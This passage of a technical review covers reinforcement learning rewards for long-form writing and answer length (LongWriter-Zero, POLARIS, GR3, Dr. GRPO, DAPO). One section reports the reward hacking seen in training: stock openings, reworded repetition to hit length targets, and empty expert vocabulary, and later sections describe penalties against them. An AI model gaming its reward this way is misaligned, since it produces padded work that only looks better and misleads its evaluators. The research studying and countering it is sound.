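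LongWriter's length score would give zero to both a 500-word and a 900-word response, whereas LongWriter-Zero's gives the 900-word response a higher score. This matters for a model that initially stops too early, because GRPO can learn only from differences in reward between responses.

The writing reward model is based on Qwen2.5-72B and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the human-labelled pairs. Its single score is meant to cover fluency, coherence and helpfulness.

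The format reward checks that the response has one planning section followed by one answer. It also penalises passages that overlap in meaning, since writing nearly identical paragraphs is an easy way to reach a target length. This check was more important than usual because Wu and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty discouraged the model from repeating itself in their 2023 experiment that rewarded length alone.

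### Averaging the advantages instead of the scores

The three rewards have different scales. Length runs from 0 to 1, while a Bradley-Terry reward model can give scores of any size. Adding them up would let the reward with the widest spread decide the outcome. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a separate GRPO advantage for each reward, which puts the three on a similar scale, and average the results:

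$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\hat{A}_{\text{length}} + \hat{A}_{\text{write}} + \hat{A}_{\text{format}}\big)$$

Here is an invented group of four responses, with the format reward simplified to pass or fail:

| Response | Length | Writing | Format | Average of scores | Average of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.08 |
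| D | 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 2.80 | −0.52 |

Averaging the scores puts D first, although it is far too short and fails the format check. The order follows the writing scores, which vary by six points while the others vary by at most one. Averaging the advantages instead puts B first and D last.

One drawback of separate normalisation is that it magnifies small differences. Suppose three of four responses to the 3,000-word request fall within the range and the fourth has 2,673 words, 27 too few. The length rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, and the fourth response gets a length advantage of −1.73. A 100-word response would have got the same advantage. When all four responses are within the range, length has no effect on the update.

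Averaging also lets a high score on one reward offset a low score on another, so a mediocre text can get a positive advantage by hitting its length target. *R2-Write*, which trains models to revise their drafts, limits this by counting the reward for the writing process only when the reward for the final answer is positive.

### Planning and 30 billion more tokens

Of the three versions Wu and colleagues trained, one wrote its answer straight away and another first wrote a plan covering matters such as structure, style and audience. The evaluations counted only the text after the plan. The planning version's writing scores started close to zero because it had to learn to separate the plan from the answer, but it later overtook the version without planning. The plans eventually stopped getting longer. Wu and colleagues suggest that drafting whole paragraphs in advance adds little and takes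 up space needed for the answer.

The final model also had 30 billion tokens of further pretraining before reinforcement learning. Chinese novels made up 40% of this text and English books 30%. The rest was mostly Chinese non-fiction, web writing and industry reports.

The table compares these versions with two SFT models trained on ordinary chat examples and LongWriter-6k. Arena-Write and WritingBench are tests described below. The last column covers only WritingBench's length criteria. A dash means the paper gives no score.

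| | Arena-Write | WritingBench | Length criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, planning and pretraining (LongWriter-Zero) | 1447 | 8.69 | 8.5 |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 1221 | 8.12 | 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 668 | 8.04 | 7.0 |
| SFT and pretraining | 971 | – | – |
| SFT only | 964 | 8.08 | – |

Planning accounts for most of the gain on Arena-Write, and pretraining for most of the gain on WritingBench. Adding plans to the SFT examples in LongWriter hardly changed the scores. Reinforcement learning may make better use of plans, because the model can learn which ones lead to higher rewards, but the small gain from planning on WritingBench is a reason for caution.

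The pretraining result doesn't isolate the effect of the books, because one percent of the text, or about 300 million tokens, came from the earlier planning version of the model. The final version therefore started with some of what its predecessor had learned through reinforcement learning. Only the earlier versions learned long writing without seeing any examples of the task. The final version began its own reinforcement learning with an Arena-Write rating of over 1,000, while the base model without the extra pretraining began at about 200.

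### How much better than SFT?

Arena-Write is Wu and colleagues' own test. It has 100 requests, 40 of which call for more than 2,000 words. Qwen2.5-72B compares each response with those of six other models, and the results become an Elo rating, a scale that began in chess. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to winning a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of direct comparisons. LongWriter-Zero's lead of 483 points over the plain SFT model implies that it would win about 94% of them.

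The other test, *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), has 1,239 requests in six fields, including law and literature. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a smaller critic model scores the response on each from 1 to 10. On this scale, LongWriter-Zero leads by only 0.61 points, 8.69 to 8.08.

Part of the difference between the two gaps comes from the scales. If a judge always finds one model's text slightly better, the Elo gap becomes very large while the average scores stay close. The two tests can also rank models differently. LongWriter-8B and the public chat version of Qwen2.5-72B score 7.91 and 7.90 on WritingBench but 457 and 911 on Arena-Write.

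Both headline comparisons give LongWriter-Zero an advantage, because the SFT model in them didn't have the extra pretraining. When both methods start from the same base model without that pretraining, reinforcement learning with planning leads SFT by 257 points on Arena-Write but by only 0.04 on WritingBench. If neither model plans, SFT scores higher on both tests, by 964 to 668 on Arena-Write and 8.08 to 8.04 on WritingBench. These results support reinforcement learning only when it is combined with planning. A comparison with an SFT model trained to plan first would also have been useful.

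The extra pretraining raised the Arena-Write rating by 226 points with reinforcement learning, but by only 7 with SFT. Wu and colleagues conclude that the examples limit what SFT can achieve. This is plausible for the examples they used, but others worked better. Wu, Mei and colleagues trained two chat models with seven and eight billion parameters on 12,000 selected writing examples, and both scored 8.49 on WritingBench. The critic that graded the test had also selected the examples, which could give these models an unfair advantage. But training on all 24,000 examples gave nearly the same scores, 8.46 and 8.45.

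Both tests have weaknesses for long writing. Wu and colleagues built their writing reward from the same model that judges Arena-Write, so the judge and the reward may favor the same kinds of writing. They also used Arena-Write to monitor training. Under a judge prompt they published for the test, the judge checks whether a response is long and detailed enough and allows "properly justified repetition". These criteria are reasonable when the user wants a long text, but they could also lead the judge to credit padding.

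The judgments of WritingBench's critic matched people's on 83% of comparisons. However, Wu, Mei and colleagues capped its input at 2,048 tokens, or fewer than 1,400 words. If the LongWriter-Zero study kept this setting, the critic's scores could not have reflected the later pages of a long response. According to the LongWriter-Zero paper, the critic was trained on human annotations, but its developers collected the training data using language models.

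On LongWriter's benchmark, LongWriter-Zero scored 84.2 for length and 88.4 for quality. LongWriter-9B-DPO had scored 82.6 and 85.4 with less than a third as many parameters.

### Verdicts from GPT-4.1 and from people

Wu and colleagues also compared LongWriter-Zero with six leading models of the time on about 200 real requests. They chose GPT-4.1 as the judge because none of the six came from OpenAI, and had it judge each pair of responses in both orders. Counting ties as half a win, LongWriter-Zero won more than 62% of comparisons against each model, and as many as 98.2%.

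Three people with undergraduate degrees compared LongWriter-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, both much larger models. They declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did when the differences were subtle, which lowered the win rates, but they still preferred LongWriter-Zero to both. This is the best evidence that people, and not only other models, rate its writing highly. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats SFT, because the people never saw texts from the SFT model.

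Wu and colleagues equate a rating of around 1,400 with winning nearly 80% of comparisons against models such as DeepSeek-R1. That win rate looks too high, because DeepSeek-R1's rating was 1,343, and on the usual Elo scale even LongWriter-Zero's final lead of 104 points implies a win rate of only 65%.

### Faults that still earned a reward

Despite the format check, Wu and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking during training.

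Some texts began with a stock phrase such as "Early morning", which scored well with the writing reward model whatever the story was about. A rater comparing two stories might reasonably prefer the one that sets a scene, and the reward model can learn to reward the phrase instead of the scene. Neither of the other rewards discourages this, because a stock opening has no effect on length and appears only once in each text.

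The model also repeated passages with slight changes to reach the length target. Suppose it has written 2,000 good words for a 3,000-word request and has nothing new to add. Another 700 words of restatement would raise its length reward from 0.74 to 1. Exact copies would lower the format reward, but the format check had trouble detecting reworded ones. The writing reward may fall only slightly, because it is a single score for the whole text. Unlike a repetition loop, this kind of repetition can therefore increase the total reward.

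In the third case, the model inserted unnecessary sophisticated terms, which made the text sound expert without adding content. This again exploits the writing reward, because its reward model gave slightly higher scores to text with such words. The format check can't detect the problem if the terms are all different.

Wu and colleagues added stricter structural checks and several stages of repetition detection. These greatly reduced the most common faults but didn't eliminate them.

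### Accuracy and consistency

None of the three rewards measures whether a text is true. The people who labelled the preference pairs may have rejected some obvious errors, but the reward model has no access to sources, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one and seem as helpful. The length reward may also increase the risk of false statements by encouraging the model to write more. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues tested, the share of unsupported facts rose with length.

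An example in the paper shows how this can happen. A user asks for a job advertisement and mentions that the company has sold clothes on Amazon for seven years. LongWriter-Zero's advertisement requires candidates to have at least seven years' experience, which the user never asked for, and promises the successful applicant a direct line to the chief executive. The text is polished and well organised, but an employer who posted it unchanged could mislead applicants.

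The writing reward is supposed to cover coherence, but it didn't prevent a contradiction in another printed example, a ghost story of about 400 words. The user had asked for clear logic, but the narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by their mother and in the next paragraph says that she died giving birth to them. The model's plan included both the death in childbirth and a reminder to check for inconsistencies, so planning a check doesn't guarantee that the model will carry it out.

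Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench* that current reward models still judge long responses poorly. When they placed errors at different points in a response, the models' performance varied with the error's position and the text's length. A contradiction on page nine may therefore affect the reward differently from the same contradiction on page one.

*From General Reward to Targeted Reward* (2025) addresses the missing check on content more directly. Its method, ProxyReward, scores how completely and accurately a text covers specific questions instead of rating its overall quality. A model generates the training data. The method suits informative texts better than fiction because one can list what a reader should learn from them.

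### Tests of newer rewards

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) independently tested LongWriter-Zero on short stories and described its main failure as runaway length with heavy self-repetition. The model ranked 13th of 14 and last of 15 in two sets of pairwise comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash. Its texts in *Lost in Stories* were also too long. Fiction was its weakest field on WritingBench, so these results may not apply to reports.

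Other writing rewards have produced similar faults. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a reward model that scores one response at a time with one that compares two. Training with single scores led to responses about 50% longer than those of an SFT model. Explanations and self-praise added after the actual text were more than three times as long. With the pairwise reward, responses were 3% longer than the SFT model's, and the explanations were less than half as long. The two runs used different training algorithms, so the type of reward may not explain the whole difference.

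*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) measured repeated sequences of words in texts by Qwen3-4B. Training the model with scores from a list of criteria raised its repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. The paper's own method, which combines pairwise comparisons with a curriculum, lowered it to 7.5. But this measure would miss much of the rewording that Wu and colleagues described.

Even a measure that recognised paraphrases could miss repetition in a plot, because the sentences can all be different. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes adding penalties during training as faults appear. At step 30 of training on creative writing, the method added a penalty for stories that ran past 2,000 words by introducing a series of villains or confrontations that all played out the same way. At step 45 it added one for repeated epilogues that only restated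 the theme. By step 55 it had also added one for characters who lecture each other on philosophy, a fault that resembles LongWriter-Zero's use of impressive vocabulary.

Rajendhran and colleagues tried to make the writing reward more specific. Gemini 3 Flash scored each story on six strengths, such as character and pacing, and ten weaknesses, including generic language and predictability. The final reward also penalized repetition and missing the length target, and severely malformed stories couldn't receive a positive quality reward.

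This scoring was biased toward short stories, the opposite of the usual length bias, because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find fault. To correct this, the researchers multiplied the reward by the square root of the share of the requested length that the response reached, with a minimum of 0.15. A 1,000-word response to a request for 4,000 words keeps half its reward. The researchers preferred this to a dominant length penalty, which had often made training unstable.

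POLARIS also places a human-written story in each GRPO group, alongside five written by the model. The mean and standard deviation come only from the model's stories. The human story usually scores higher, so training raises its probability too, which gives the model something to learn from even when its own stories are about equally good. Unlike LongWriter-Zero, this method needs example texts, but only 1,388 of them, each at most 4,000 words long.

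The researchers compared it with SFT and with ordinary GRPO on the same data. GPT-5.4 scored the stories on the scale used for training, where the faults can push a score below zero:

| | All stories | Requests for 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| With SFT | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| With GRPO | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| With POLARIS | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Human stories | 68.7 | 71.4 |

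SFT made the model write far too much and lowered the quality of its writing. Most of the improvement came from GRPO with the detailed reward, and the human stories helped mainly with the longest requests. On those, the POLARIS model wrote 72% of the requested length. Each method had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

This test uses the same criteria as the training reward, which favours the models trained on them. As a separate check, two human annotators compared the POLARIS model with the original and preferred it in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. They also found its language heavy and full of jargon in places, and noticed contradictory details. Rajendhran and colleagues had added a penalty for overwrought language after models trained for the six strengths produced purple prose, but it did not fully solve the problem.

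## Group Relative Reward Rescaling: stopping answers from growing during training

LongWriter-Zero estimates a suitable length for every request, but most reinforcement learning for chat sets no length range, and answers tend to grow during training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B. Under plain GRPO, the model's answers on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, grew from an average of 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With the paper's method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), the answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored slightly higher.

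In the chat runs, the rewards came from a reward model, which can learn to favor longer answers from its training pairs, as Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. In mathematics, a program checks the answer, and length grows because more working slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. Li and colleagues wanted one method that would work in both settings.

### When a near-empty answer wins

The obvious remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Suppose a model writes three answers: a good one of 1,600 tokens that scores 0.8, one of 1,300 tokens that scores 0.6, and a nearly empty one of 100 tokens that scores 0.1. Their average length is 1,000 tokens. If each answer's penalty is 0.5 times its length divided by the average length, the penalty is 0.8 for the 1,600-token answer and 0.05 for the 100-token answer.

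GR3 multiplies the reward instead. If $R$ is the reward, $\ell$ the length of the answer and $\bar{\ell}$ the average length in the group, the new reward is

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.33, the longest answer keeps 65% of its reward, the middle one 70% and the shortest 97%.

| Tokens | Original score | After subtraction | After GR3 | Advantage, original | Advantage, subtraction | Advantage, GR3 |
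|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1,300 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.34 | −1.22 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.36 | 1.22 | −1.38 |

Subtracting a length penalty ranks the near-empty answer first, because its smaller penalty more than makes up for its poor quality. GR3 multiplies the answer's reward of 0.1 by 0.97, which leaves it low, at 0.097.

A weaker penalty, such as subtracting 0.1 times relative length, would leave these three answers in their original order. But if all three answers to a mathematics problem are wrong and score 0, even a tiny penalty gives the shortest one an advantage of 1.39, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and length is the only difference left. GR3 multiplies the rewards instead of subtracting from them, so the three zeros stay equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

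Li and colleagues argue that GR3 therefore applies little pressure on length when quality is low. This is true for a poor answer grouped with better ones, but not for a group of equally poor answers with scores above zero. If all three answers scored 0.1, GRPO would magnify the small differences between their rescaled scores, and the 100-token answer would get an advantage of 1.40, the same as if all three scored 0.9.

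In the experiments, every subtracted penalty quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward, while the reward under GR3 kept rising. In mathematics, length is often penalised only when the answer is correct. Chat answers aren't simply correct or incorrect, so the penalty was applied only to answers above a minimum score. Each of the several minimums tested produced lower rewards than plain GRPO and made the answers shorter than they were before training.

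### Choosing the strength of the penalty

If $\alpha$ is too large, the model learns mainly to write less. The rule for choosing it considers an imaginary answer with the highest reward in the group, $R_{\max}$, and average length. This answer should not get a negative advantage, which means that

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \;\geq\; \text{mean}(\hat{R})$$

In the group above, the left side is 0.60 and the right side is 0.35. Li and colleagues run a short trial at the start of training and choose the largest $\alpha$ that meets the condition at least 99.9% of the time.

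For mathematics this gave 0.33. They then compared it with other values on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| Plain GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| GR3, α = 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |
| GR3, α = 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 | 88.9 | 2,838 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
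| GR3, α = 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
| GR3, α = 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |

The chosen value did well on both tests. A value of 1.00 shortened the working on MATH-500 by 84% and left accuracy slightly below where it started.

The chat runs used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, about 250 times weaker. With this value, an answer of twice the average length loses about 0.1% more of its reward than an average one, so length matters only between answers with almost equal rewards. Such near-ties may become common as training goes on, because the chat reward passes the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score through the function $\sigma$, which levels off at 1. A lead of seven points gives 0.9991 and a lead of eight gives 0.9997. If the eight-point answer is 50% longer than average and the seven-point answer is of average length, GR3 ranks the shorter one higher.

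This could explain why answer length rose early in the chat runs and then fell. Li and colleagues describe this pattern as the model first improving its answers and then removing parts that are no longer needed.

### Chat, mathematics and code

These are the chat results. A judge compares pairs of answers in both tests, but only the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
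|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| With plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| With GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| With plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| With GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score by six. The two tests use different requests, but the most obvious explanation is length, since the AlpacaEval answers had become almost three times as long. GR3 improved both scores, and it matched or beat plain GRPO on Arena-Hard even though any bias towards longer answers would have favoured plain GRPO.

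Length may not explain most of an Arena-Hard gain in general. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also trained models with a reward model, and correcting for length and formatting lowered their Arena-Hard win rates by only 2.4 to 2.9 points. But answers grew much less in that study, from 668 tokens to at most 729 on AlpacaEval.

In mathematics, GR3 raised a seven-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 52.4 to 60.1 and cut its responses from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Plain GRPO reached 57.1 with 11,079 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GR3 scored 41.6, slightly below plain GRPO's 42.4, and used about a third fewer tokens.

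Li and colleagues suggest that GR3 sometimes beats plain GRPO because shorter reasoning concentrates the reward on the steps that matter. They didn't test this directly, but an example in their paper is consistent with it. In the example, a skater facing north spins 2,250 degrees to her right, and the model must work out which way she ends up facing. The GRPO model works out early that this is six full turns plus 90 degrees, but then rechecks the calculation many times and never gives a final answer. The GR3 model checks once and answers "east".

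### GRPO's own length normalisation

Answers can also grow because GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the same division favours brevity among correct answers, because shorter ones get a larger positive update per token.

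Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly every response gets right or nearly every response gets wrong. Removing it also avoids amplifying a reward model's slight bias toward longer responses.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew under both while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on five benchmarks were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. All five open-source PPO implementations that they examined had the same problem as GRPO, dividing by response length even though the published PPO formula doesn't.

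*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same conclusion about wrong answers, but *Cliff* (2026) disputes that GRPO has a general tendency to lengthen text. If a correct answer has 200 tokens and an advantage of 1, and a wrong one has 400 tokens and an advantage of −1, the end-of-text token is weighted by 1/200 in the first and −1/400 in the second, so the model learns to stop sooner. By this analysis, GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones.

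The two accounts are compatible, because Liu and colleagues compare wrong answers with each other and *Cliff* considers the whole group. A small measurement in *R²PO* (2026) fits the first account better. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. The test had only 100 questions, though, so the difference could come from which questions the model still got wrong.

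Neither fix would stop a biased reward model from lengthening chat answers, because the longer answers would get the positive advantages. The GRPO formula in the GR3 paper already leaves out the division by length. If the software matched the formula, the doubling on Arena-Hard must have had another cause, most likely the reward model.

### DAPO's penalty for overlong responses

Training software must limit the length of responses, and it usually counts a response that hits the limit as wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this penalizes sound reasoning for being too long. In *DAPO*, their openly documented training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaving the cut-off responses out of the update raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36.

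They then added a penalty that starts before the limit. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, falls linearly to −1 at 20,480 and stays there, so an 18,432-token response loses 0.5 of reward. The AIME score rose from 38 to 41 when they added the penalty. They added the system's techniques one at a time in a fixed order, and the gain might have been larger or smaller in a different order.

Although this penalty is subtracted, it can't make a short wrong answer beat a long correct one. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer at the length limit still totals 0, while a wrong answer totals at most −1. The danger in the three-answer example arises when the penalty can exceed the difference in quality between answers, and graded rewards often produce differences that small.

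*DAPO* also gives every token in the batch equal weight, as LongWriter did in SFT. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, and averaging within each response had penalised those tokens too weakly. Yu and colleagues didn't aim to stop all growth, because longer responses gave the model room to try more complex reasoning. A fixed limit like this doesn't affect responses under 16,384 tokens, so it wouldn't stop a chat answer from doubling from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

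### Higher scores without a length reward

Better scores can hide length inflation. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write instructions for practical tasks, such as glazing nuts in a slow cooker. An eight-billion-parameter judge model checked the instructions for any mistake or omission serious enough to make them fail. The score is the percentage of instructions in which the judge found none.

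The training reward added together the judge's verdict, a check on the numbering of the steps and a length reward. If $r$ is the length of the response divided by that of a reference text from the web, the length reward is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r-1| \leq 0.2 \\[4pt] e^{-5(|r-1|-0.2)/0.8} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response half as long as the reference and one 50% longer both get 0.15. Removing the length reward had a large effect:

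| | Score before training | With length reward | Tokens | Without length reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 98 | 54.4 | 130 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 97 | 67.0 | 149 |

A developer who looked only at the scores would drop the length reward. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the judge's preference for length. In an early test, they made instructions wordier while trying not to add information, and the scores could still rise.

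But some of the gain may be real. The judge also fails instructions that leave out a necessary time or temperature, and 50 more tokens leave room for those details. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, confirmed that the models trained with the length reward improved, but they didn't score the models trained without it. Chang and colleagues call the runs without the reward preliminary, so the share of the gain due to padding is still unknown.

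### Graded rewards and requests for long text

GR3 can also make training discourage the better answer in a group. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and a group has two answers, one scoring 0.80 at 30% above the average length and one scoring 0.74 at 30% below it. GR3 changes their rewards to 0.58 and 0.61, so the better answer now has the lower reward. According to *DRPO*, the same effect reduces accuracy in mathematics when developers add length rewards to GRPO.

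Li and colleagues show that some reversals are unavoidable. If nearly all the answers in a group are correct, the longest correct one gets a negative advantage no matter how small $\alpha$ is. They therefore discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward.

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used stored responses to count how often GR3 reverses the direction of training. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, it did so for 11.7% of responses when rewards were graded, and for 0.3% when the same rewards were reduced to pass or fail. Their alternative, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to the shorter answers among those with a positive advantage, so it never changes an advantage's sign.

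They compared the methods on instruction following, difficult chat requests and creative writing. The scores are averages over the three, and the token counts include the models' reasoning:

| | Qwen3-4B | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Reward for quality only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR3 | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
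| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

GR3 shortened the responses by about a third but kept only 75.5% and 70.2% of the improvement in quality. When Weng and colleagues set the reversed advantages to zero during training, the first figure rose to 86.8%, so the reversals caused part of the loss. The comparison puts GR3 at a disadvantage, because its $\alpha$ of 0.3 for Qwen3-4B was over 200 times the value Li and colleagues had used for chat. But Weng and colleagues tried several strengths with that model, and GR3 lost some quality at every one.

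GR3 also requires rewards that are never negative. If two bad answers both score −2, multiplying the longer one's score by 0.65 gives −1.3 and multiplying the shorter one's by 0.97 gives −1.94, so the longer answer would get the higher reward. Raw scores from a reward model are often negative, so a developer has to convert them first.

For long-form writing, the greater problem is that GR3 favours the shorter of two equally good answers, whatever length the user asked for. Suppose a user wants 6,000 words and the model writes one response of 6,000 words and another of 3,000. At an $\alpha$ of 0.33, the longer response needs a reward 18% higher to rank above the shorter one. At the $\alpha$ used for chat, it needs a reward less than 0.1% higher, so a reward that marked down the shorter response for its missing half would easily outweigh the penalty. If the reward measured only the quality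 of the prose, the penalty would still favour the shorter response, and the model would learn to stop early. A two-sided length reward like the one in *How2Everything* avoids this but needs a target length. Li and colleagues tested GR3 only on chat, mathematics and code, and their chat training capped responses at 4,096 tokens, or about 2,700 words.
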